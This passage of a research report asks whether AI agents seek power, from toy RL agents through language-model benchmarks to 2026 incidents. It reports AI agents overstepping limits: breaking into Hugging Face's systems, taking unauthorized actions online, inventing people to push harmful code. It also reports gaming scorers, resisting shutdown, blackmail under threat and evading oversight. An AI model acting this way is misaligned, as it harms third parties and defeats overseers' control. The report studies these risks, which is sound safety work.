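Real choices are rarely so tidy, because taking one path usually closes off another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over a lottery. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes:

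- *Veto.* The agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- *Boost.* The agent raises one outcome to a probability of 3/12, and the other nine have 1/12 each.

An agent that is happy with any outcome except one is certain to be satisfied with the veto, but has only an 11/12 chance with the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/9 chance with the veto and a 1/4 chance with the boost. The first agent should therefore choose the veto, and the second should choose the boost. Which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants, which we were assuming we didn't know.

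The problem mostly goes away when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could have the veto, the boost or anything better, so whatever it wants, no other position is worth more to it, and nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best for agents with a good chance of such power, unless their prospects without it are very good or trying to get it has very large downsides. If many agents hold each other in check, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they want, the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

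Even then, gaining power need not mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as hiders and seekers do by design. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals. But he thinks precise probabilities matter less than one might suppose, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

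His result weakens the evidence from weak agents, both for and against the thesis. If a language model with few permissions doesn't try to gain more, that is only slight evidence about a system that could succeed, because the thesis predicts little about agents with no prospect of great power. (A later section covers whether this makes the thesis impossible to test in time.) A weak agent that does grab things also gives the pessimist little support, because its particular situation usually explains the behavior, as the scarcity of apples did in Gathering.

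Whether an agent counts as weak depends on its world. An agent doesn't need to be clever to have near-absolute power if its world is small and nobody in it can resist. The only armed agent in the common-pool harvest game came closer to this than most toy agents, and it did take a territory. But Perolat and colleagues gave their agents a single goal, collecting apples, while Tarsney's result is about what agents would do across many different goals.

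## Whether findings about narrow agents carry over to general systems

We can't learn from the theorems how often real agents will seek control, so we have to infer it from trained agents. Medical researchers make a similar inference when they test a drug on mice. Either inference is only as reliable as the finding's external validity, which is how well it holds outside the setting that produced it.

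Skeptics think the toy findings have very little external validity. Their objection combines three claims:

- *Narrow.* Each agent does one task.
- *Brittle.* Small changes break its behavior.
- *Non-generalizing.* The behavior stays in the world where the agent learned it.

All three are broadly true of the agents in hide-and-seek and the apple games. But if an agent loses its skill in a new setting, we learn only that it is incompetent there, not whether it would have hoarded if it had kept the skill.

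### What the skeptics' claims imply

Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, relays a blogger's argument that reinforcement learning needs more data and time to settle on a policy as the world gets bigger and more varied. In practice, the blogger says, it has done so only in tightly constrained settings such as simple video games. This fits the toy agents well, and it helps explain why developers of general systems start with a network that has already learned from human text. But developers then use reinforcement learning on that network for tasks such as coding, so the argument doesn't rule out reinforcement learning in general systems.

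Narrowness can make an agent more acquisitive or less. An agent with a single source of reward, like Omohundro's chess robot, has no reason to limit what it takes. But a narrow agent has few uses for what it takes. A hider can do nothing with a ramp except keep it from the seekers, while a general system could use money or computing power for almost any task.

Brittleness is mostly a problem of competence. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) explain why fixing it might not help. They describe an agent with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy in new settings, but if the scoring is wrong, they also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

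Suppose the scoring part of such an agent gives a point for every key, and the agent enters a maze with ten keys and three chests. If it predicts poorly, it gets lost and finds four keys, one more than it can use, but if it predicts well, it finds all ten and has seven to spare. Greater robustness alone won't correct the agent's goals. Broader training may also improve the scoring, since it gives the agent more evidence about what its designers want.

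Brittleness would be evidence against the pessimist's view if a small change stopped an agent's acquisitive behavior but left its skills intact. For example, if a hider stopped locking ramps when somebody repainted them, but still ran, hid and built shelters as well as before, its tendency to take control would be very shallow.

Pessimists argue from the possibility that similar training will produce a similar habit in another system, so the fact that the hiders' behavior stays in its own world only partly answers them. Baker and colleagues' hiders gained only modestly from their experience when they moved to new tasks, and nobody expects one of them to start locking things in another program. But when a chemical gives a rat cancer, we worry that the chemical might do the same to us, even though the rat can't give us its cancer.

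A general system might also apply a habit much more widely than a hider could. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments on language models that had opposite results. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. Its ideas for making money all involved theft and violence. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's language model, Claude, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. This version cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary one elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that someone would grade it and made the grader clearly visible.

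Neither experiment was about gathering resources. They suggest that how far a habit spreads in a language model depends on which situations the model treats as alike, and researchers can't yet predict this reliably.

### When a finding travels

Philosophers of science have thought about this problem for longer than AI researchers have. Nancy Cartwright describes a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children better. It seemed to work, but a similar program in Bangladesh achieved little. In many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching the mothers changed less. The Tamil Nadu program relied on mothers controlling the food, which nobody could have learned from its results alone.

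In *Across the Boundaries* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that we can extrapolate a finding to another population or system when the mechanism that produced it is also at work there. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mold that grows on grain and nuts, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. In both animals, the liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, but mice have an enzyme that neutralizes this compound very efficiently. Rats and people are much worse at neutralizing it, so rats are the better guide to aflatoxin's effects on people.

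This reasoning faces a difficulty that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to people, we seem to need to know what the poison does in people, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the rats. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the mechanism where a difference is likely and would matter. For example, researchers can study human liver enzymes in a dish without giving anyone the poison.

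We can try this with the hiders. They came to lock ramps through something like four stages:

- *Usefulness.* Controlling the ramp raised their score.
- *Discovery.* They happened to try it during training.
- *Reinforcement.* Training made the successful actions more likely.
- *No counterweight.* Nothing in the reward function or in what they had learned outweighed the gain.

General systems most clearly share the reinforcement stage, because developers also train them partly by reward. Usefulness varies by task, and researchers can often judge it from the task itself. Discovery should usually be easier for a system that has read about ramps, locks and passwords than for one that has to find them by chance.

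Narrow agents and language models differ most in what holds them back from acquiring more, which is also the hardest thing to check from outside. We can test whether a language model's values outweigh the benefit of extra access by offering it the access and seeing what it does. That gives us direct evidence about the language model, and results from toy agents add little to it. For present systems, then, toy environments are mainly useful for suggesting what to test. Nobody can yet test the advanced systems that pessimists worry about most, so today's language models have to stand in for them.

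Even if a general system behaved like a narrow agent, that would not show that the same mechanism produced the behavior. Alexander Turner, on his website TurnTrout, compares an AI that gains power for itself with one that gains it temporarily to complete an assigned task. Both take the same actions, so rewarding those actions might strengthen either motive. Turner adds that we often want an AI to gain power on its user's behalf, so training can't simply penalize every such action.

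More toy experiments of the usual kind would not help much with the counterweight, because applying their results to general systems requires what the philosopher Toby Ord calls hyperpolation. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, defines this as estimating a function at points outside the space in which all the existing data lie. Suppose we measure how a plant grows at many temperatures, always in the same soil. Predicting its growth at a higher temperature is extrapolation, but predicting its growth in a different soil is hyperpolation. Researchers using toy environments have varied the number of rivals, the layout of the maze and the speed at which apples grow. None of their agents had learned norms or read human text, so a prediction about systems that have done both is hyperpolation. Ord argues that hyperpolation is possible, but here it can't rest on a trend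 in the toy results, because these two factors never varied.

### How toy agents and general systems differ

The table compares a typical toy agent with a language-model agent that has tools.

| Factor | Toy agent | General system | Effect of the difference on acquisitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | One score, written by the designer | Human ratings and automatic grading across many tasks | Could go either way |
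| Rivalry | Often a direct opponent | Usually a user to help | Less |
| Time horizon | One short game | Anything from one reply to a long project | More, as tasks get longer |
| Available actions | A handful | Whatever its tools allow, including asking | Could go either way |
| Understanding of norms | None | Considerable | Less, if the system acts on it |
| Training on human text | None | Vast amounts | Could go either way |

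The difference in reward only partly supports the skeptic. Ngo and colleagues note that human feedback rewards models for appearing harmless and ethical as well as for being useful. People can therefore mark a model down for grabbing things, a penalty the hiders didn't face. But they can mark down only what they notice. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that people rated on how well it grasped a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Ratings could similarly teach a model to take things where nobody is looking.

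Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, is more worried. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models whose goal is to score highly, and that they sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. If he is right, a general system has the same goal in all its graded tasks, and extra resources or access would often help it reach that goal. Turner's warning about treating reward as the agent's goal applies here, so Christiano's claim needs evidence from the models' behavior and can't be inferred from their training alone.

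The difference in rivalry is more clearly reassuring. The hiders and the agents in Gathering had rivals to shut out, while a language-model agent usually works for someone who wants it to succeed and will often give it what it needs. It is less reassuring when developers make agents compete or when a user wants an advantage over someone else.

Longer tasks tend to have the opposite effect, because resources often take time or effort to acquire and bring benefits later. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes to get access to a faster server, which then saves it one minute per file. Getting access would lose it 20 minutes overall if it had ten files to process, but save it four and a half hours if it had 300. Leibo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their agents, which attacked more when they gave more weight to later rewards. But a long project also gives people more time to notice the access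 and take it away, which lowers its value.

The range of available actions determines how much an agent must risk or give up to gain control. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world easily. Without that assumption, an AI faces real tradeoffs before it tries, while the hiders faced hardly any.

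A general system has more to gain than a hider, since it might copy itself, rent computers or obtain passwords, but it also has more harmless alternatives. A hider can't ask the seekers to leave the ramp alone, while a language-model agent that runs out of time can ask its user for another hour. So the same need might lead a toy agent to seize something and a general system to ask for it.

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so we can't work out their net direction. People on both sides rely most on norms and human text, the two factors that have no counterpart in the toy agents.

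### What models learn from human text

Stuart Russell once imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. In his scenario, the system gives every living person tumors within weeks so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors, it said no, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

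Thorstad draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models consistently show a good deal of moral understanding. On this view, a language model is much less likely than a simple agent to exploit a flaw in how someone stated a goal, because it can infer what the person meant, which makes the crudest misreadings unlikely. The key collector had no way to infer that people wanted the chests open.

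Thorstad distinguishes two ways a misaligned agent could still accept a catastrophe. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that achieving it outweighs the harm. Moral understanding is a better answer to underweighting than to swamping. Suppose an agent values disempowering people at −1,000 and each solved research problem at 1. It understands that disempowerment is terrible, but if power would let it solve more than 1,000 extra problems, seizing power is still the better option by its own values.

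A model may also know a norm without following it. GPT-4o was answering a question about an imaginary situation, with no task to finish and nothing to gain. A more demanding test came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope". The agent continued anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

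This agent understood its instructions. It identified the limit correctly and gave reasons for crossing it, much as a person might. Qi and colleagues' version of Claude showed a similar gap between understanding a norm and following it. It refused to escape onto the internet in an ordinary conversation but could be induced to do so when it expected a grade. We can't tell from one log and one deliberately mistrained model how often this happens, so these cases don't refute Thorstad's claim that crude misreadings are unlikely. They do show that understanding a norm doesn't by itself provide the counterweight that the hiders lacked.

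Human text can also teach a model to want power, or at least to act as if it did. As Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains, a language model first learns to predict how a text continues, and so learns to imitate whoever wrote it. Developers later train it to play one character, usually a friendly assistant, but it can slip out of that character. In February 2024, users found that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot could be made to call itself SupremacyAGI if they asked about its supposed new name. It told them that it was their master and threatened them with torture if they disobeyed. The chatbot was continuing a story that the users had started and had no use for their obedience. Microsoft patched the problem within days.

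Russell thinks human text does more than give AI systems a part to play. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports his argument that the people who wrote the text want to be rich, stay alive, win votes and gain power. He expects systems that imitate them to end up with the same objectives. This argument is different from his coffee robot one, and it turns LeCun and Zador's reassurance about natural selection into a reason for concern, because natural selection did shape the people who wrote the training text.

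The skeptic can reasonably reply that people also write about keeping promises, sharing and minding their own business. Thorstad observed that hardly anyone wants to rule the world, so a faithful copy of an ordinary person would not try to. But a model can imitate many people, and the context affects which of them it imitates, so the average person's restraint is only modestly reassuring.

There is little direct evidence on copying. *Probing power seeking in LLMs*, a small study posted on a web forum, scored the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for openly malicious behavior and for quieter attempts to gain influence. Its scores were low before the researchers trained it further. But its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so the low scores don't show what it had learned from human text alone.

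According to The News International's *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi’s role in AI self-preservation behaviors*, Anthropic researchers linked blackmail by threatened models to internet stories about AI systems that fight to survive. Training on human feedback cut the misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%, while training on invented stories of AI acting ethically cut it by a factor of three or more. If that is right, text can both cause the behavior and correct it. The results are weaker evidence for the cause than for the correction, since new stories could correct a habit that came from somewhere else.

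Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, works out what to expect if models seek power for non-instrumental reasons. He argues that both reinforcement learning and the personas models adopt can produce such tendencies. Models can also be excellent at a self-contained task such as hacking but poor at judging whether it helps a larger plan. A model might therefore succeed at a dangerous step in a bid for power that had no chance of working.

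Evidence could distinguish Taylor's prediction from Tarsney's. Tarsney's account gives little reason to expect a weak agent to seek power. Taylor expects the danger to arrive earlier if a model's taste for power is copied or habitual, because such a model has no reason to wait for a good chance. It should also keep acquiring things in a usefulness test.

The toy agents had nobody to copy, so they can't help us decide whether models copy power-seeking from people. Even perfectly reassuring toy results would not rule out acquisitiveness that comes from human text.

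### Agents trained in many worlds

Agents that learn to play many games fall between the hiders and a language model with tools in generality. In 2021, DeepMind presented an early example, agents trained in XLand, which automatically generated a huge variety of three-dimensional games. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, without human text, and could then play some games that were not in their training, including a form of hide-and-seek. So an agent can be fairly general, at least within one family of games, without having learned anything from people.

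DeepMind's more recent agent has learned a great deal from people. The SIMA Team (2025) built *SIMA 2* by further training Gemini, Google's family of language models, on play from three research environments and seven commercial games. The agent sees the screen as a person would and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It follows instructions, makes plans and can explain what it is doing.

The team then tested SIMA 2 in games it had not been trained on, including ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village and gathers wood and stone. In Minecraft, they used 50 tasks involving combat, mining and crafting, each with 15 starting configurations. They report robust generalization to unfamiliar worlds, in contrast to the brittleness of earlier agents that learned from scratch. The skeptic's claims about narrowness and brittleness are therefore much weaker against SIMA 2 than against the hiders.

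These games contain many things an agent could hoard, but experiments in them have not yet shown much about hoarding. A score for completing a harvesting task shows that the agent can gather wood, not whether it stops when it has enough. The main XLand results likewise concern how well agents achieved the goals they were given. Researchers could easily test for hoarding by asking an agent for ten logs, leaving it in a forest and counting how many it takes.

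The count would be harder to interpret because SIMA 2 is broader than the hiders and has also learned from people. If it hoarded less, we wouldn't know which difference was responsible. An XLand-style agent would help because it is also broad but wasn't trained on human text.

If SIMA 2 hoarded more, it might have learned to do so from people. Recordings of people playing make up most of its training data, and people who play survival games tend to stockpile wood in case they need it later. But SIMA Team also let the agent practice in new worlds on tasks that Gemini set and scored. Researchers could measure how much surplus wood it collects before and after this practice. An increase would be hard to attribute to copying human players, since the practice adds no new recordings of them.

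## What has been observed in language-model agents

Researchers can give a language model the chance to take more than it needs and watch what it does. This tests its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, rather than its ability. A model that finds a spare password when asked shows only that it is able to, while one that goes looking for a password during a job that didn't call for it shows a propensity. Published rates of such behavior range from zero to 83%, depending largely on how the researchers set up the choice.

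### Language models in a survival game

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a toy gridworld based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent spends 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 by reaching an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agent no goal.

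In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One attacker sent the other agent an apology first. The remaining five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials.

These figures come from very few trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the published averages and spreads also fit six trials per model, so 83.3% probably means five out of six. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

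Another test gave the agents the task of going north and collecting treasure within 20 steps. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the prompt warned that the agent would have to cross poison and would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison, four models complied only a third of the time. Masumori and Ikegami see this as self-preservation overriding a task. But the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, which suggests that the poison usually stopped them. An agent that expects to die on the way has a good reason to turn back even if it cares only about the treasure.

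The researchers attribute the behavior to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. Russell made the same argument about the text that models learn from. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because every model in it was trained on human text. The attacks are also hard to call acquisitive in this report's sense, which is taking more than a task requires, because the agents had no task.

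### Three other explanations

A rate like 83% may measure something other than a propensity. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses three confounders (other factors that could produce the same behavior).

Ambiguous instructions are one possible explanation for apparent resistance to shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behavior, reported high rates of sabotage when it tried to shut down models that were working through simple maths problems. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a follow-up analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda indicated that unclear instructions and the exact wording of the prompt could explain much of this. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to accept shutdown has to guess which instruction takes priority. If it guesses wrong, it appears to be trying to stay on.

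Role-play is another possible explanation. A prompt that reads like a survival story may lead a model to play a desperate character, just as talk of a new name produced SupremacyAGI. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence to their prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a real survival instinct, since it attacked less when told it was playing a game. The result fits role-play at least as well, and the original prompt had already asked the agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings". Even if it is an instinct, one sentence mostly suppressed it, so it is a weak basis for predicting what a model will do at work.

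A model may also detect that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would elsewhere, so this confounder can hide a propensity, whereas ambiguity and role-play mostly create the appearance of one. Detecting the test can also make behavior worse, because a model that treats its surroundings as unreal may treat breaking rules as harmless.

### How often agents overstep in ordinary work

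Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to avoid these problems by giving agents dull office work and very little encouragement to misbehave. In the benchmark by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, an agent works at a computer terminal on one of seven tasks, such as keeping a team's cloud services running on a short budget. Each task has an official method, set out in policy documents, and a shortcut that the prompt doesn't mention. In the budget task, the agent can scale down services and ask for more money, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program checks the state of the computer afterward to see whether the agent took the shortcut, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's motives.

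The researchers ran ten models on every task in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three tasks accounted for 73 cases. Of these, only the budget task is about taking resources. The other two tempt the agent to override a maintenance control or to keep a computer running past its scheduled shutdown.

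The second benchmark uses a definition closer to this report's. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) made each model the administrator of a Linux computer, worked out the least access and resources that each task needed, and looked for anything beyond that. For instance, an agent asked to set up secure remote login might also add a key of its own so that it could get back in later. Each of the seven models did a sequence of ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total.

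A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers upheld 40 of those flags. After this correction, the rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the other five models was above 1.54%. The average rate for resource gathering in particular was 0.87% before correction. That figure is not very reliable, because the scores for separate categories are not fully consistent. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 3.7% on resource gathering but only 0.8% on power-seeking of all kinds.

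Some of the flagged behavior was probably confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what the work involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination and say that Gemini's score would have been lower if they had counted hallucination separately. Grok 4 Fast had a clean record, but it usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns, which gave it fewer occasions to take something it shouldn't. It completed no more than 43% of tasks in any condition.

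To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and resist being stopped. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can catch blatant cases, though it might miss subtle ones. These runs averaged 9.3% for overall power-seeking, while the same model averaged 6.0% without such instructions. If both numbers are shares of tasks, 6.0% is closer to the score for deliberate power-seeking than it might seem.

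Visible test awareness doesn't seem to explain the low rates in *Instrumental Choices*. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the agents' written responses and readable reasoning summaries, and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs where an agent suspected a test. In ten of them, the agent didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini model reasoned that breaking the policy would mean failing an "alignment test". The search couldn't detect suspicions the agents didn't write down.

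Azarm and colleagues sometimes interrupted the agent with a security alert telling it to abandon its task. The alert included a code that the agent had seen at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as user messages rather than system messages. The researchers could not send Claude a system message partway through a conversation. These refusals were ambiguous, since a suspicious employee might have done the same, and the researchers sensibly scored them separately from power-seeking.

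The models in both benchmarks are behind the current frontier. GPT-6 Astra, which played the hider and the seeker in *AgentGarten*, is newer than any of them. A low rate in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore a record of recent models in short tasks, and newer ones could be better or worse. (The next section covers how much a count of zero can rule out.)

### What changes the rate

The eight versions of each task in *Instrumental Choices* are more informative than the overall rate, because each version changes one thing about the situation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and for the version with the official route blocked. The other counts below follow from the differences they report and the total of 86.

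| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

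The overall figure of 5.1% includes 86 cases, but the rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of them. In the four versions that clearly forbade it and left the official route open, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, a rise of 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. In one such run of the budget task, the agent had done everything it was allowed to and was still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In the same position, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the accounts afterward. By the definitions given earlier, GLM-5.1 took no more than its task required. It acted against instructions and at another team's expense, which makes it more like a hider locking a ramp than the key collector.

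The two permitted versions test whether agents take the shortcut because it is useful. The rules allow the shortcut in both, but it helps with the task in only one. Agents took the useful shortcut in 17 runs and the useless one in a single run, which is what we should expect if they acquire things as a means to an end. This is also some evidence against Taylor's suggestion that models may have a copied or habitual taste for power. The numbers are small, though, and a habit would be hard to detect in a model that takes even the useful shortcut only 8% of the time.

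Threats and high stakes had surprisingly little effect. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference to the count in *Instrumental Choices*. In *SysAdmin*, the rate of flagged power-seeking was 1% when agents were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests, and 2% without the warning. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. When its pass rate fell below the threshold, it tried to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and it said openly that this was why.

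Power-seeking seems to be more common in harder tasks. Azarm and colleagues found it in 8.7% of the tasks that took an agent 16 to 20 turns, and in 1% of those it finished within five. Some of the difference may again be due to Gemini's hallucination, which has more time to develop in a long task. But the pattern agrees with the blocked-route result, because an agent still working after 16 turns has probably found that the obvious way doesn't work.

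Most agents that broke a rule in *Instrumental Choices* had a chance to read it first. A review by other language models supported a deliberate shortcut toward the task in 83 of the 86 rule-breaking cases. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. Opening the policy doesn't prove that the agent understood it, but ignorance of the rule can't be the usual explanation.

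Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran three blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They then tested three simple remedies separately: a reminder of the policy, a specific prohibition in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the job was stuck. Each reduced the count to 4 of 18. The approved report is a gentler version of LeCun's brake, because it gives the agent an acceptable way to stop. However, one agent filed the report after it had already overridden the control and finished the job.

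### Whether reinforcement learning raises the rate

If optimization produces control-seeking, more reinforcement learning should make a language model more inclined to seek control. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 written scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. The model being tested describes what it would do, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 1, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as instrumental behavior.

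Comparing two finished models on such a test can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they usually differ in many other ways. In October 2026, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, got around this by testing one model at 16 points in its training. The developers of OLMo-3, an open family of language models, had published the copies they saved along the way. The 7-billion-parameter version went through three stages after its initial training on text:

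- *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model learned to imitate example answers.
- *Preference optimization.* The model learned from pairs of answers to favor the better one.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The model earned reward when a program could verify its answer, for instance by checking a sum or running some code.

| Point in training | Answers counted as instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
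| After preference optimization | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising during preference optimization and early reinforcement learning, then falling. The evidence for the fall is stronger. More than half of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% happened before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is a single high reading between two much lower ones. With 76 scenarios, the jump from 34.2% to 46.1% amounts to nine answers. The judges were also least reliable at step 200, where a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. The rate may therefore have stayed near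 its level after preference optimization until reinforcement learning brought it down.

A larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, also ended lower than it began, falling from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4%. The researchers tested it only at those two points, so they would have missed any peak in between.

These results count against a simple version of the pessimist's claim, in which any reinforcement learning pushes a model toward seeking control. They are weaker evidence about what models do, because the model has to describe a plan rather than carry it out, and some scenarios encourage a sinister one. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt, and it has to include any steps that people might not notice immediately. Every answer also had a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the later copies of the model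 used more of their tokens thinking aloud before giving a plan, the limit could explain part of the fall.

The kind of reward matters too. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, money, passwords or a longer life would not help a model earn points for correct sums. We would therefore expect the fall if agents become acquisitive only where the task rewards it. Reinforcement learning on long computer tasks, where extra access can raise the score, would be a much better test of the pessimist's view.

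### When agents under test acted on real systems

Agents' behavior in tests in the summer of 2026 makes a rate of 2% or 5% look less comforting. The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

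Many of the agents were supposed to exploit a weakness that couldn't be exploited. They set out to fool the program that scored them. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how the scoring program worked, and METR found that this seemed to matter more to them than stealing answers. Along the way they gathered credentials, administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the use of someone else's computer. Like the agent quoted earlier, they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

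The other case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to talk a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

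Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Both models are newer than those in the two benchmarks, but the difference in rates from the benchmarks can't be attributed to the models alone, because the test conditions also differed. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, given the agents open access to the internet, and asked them to hack something without telling them to leave real people alone.

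The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on which agents we count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of those joined in. The 700 also did not decide independently. They read each other's messages, some assigned work to others, and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their peers. Neither benchmark tests how agents influence each other, because the agents in both work alone.

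Even so, the benchmark results gave some indication of when this would happen. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route raised the rate most, and an impossible task blocks that route completely. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt similarly led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. This is only part of the explanation, because agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

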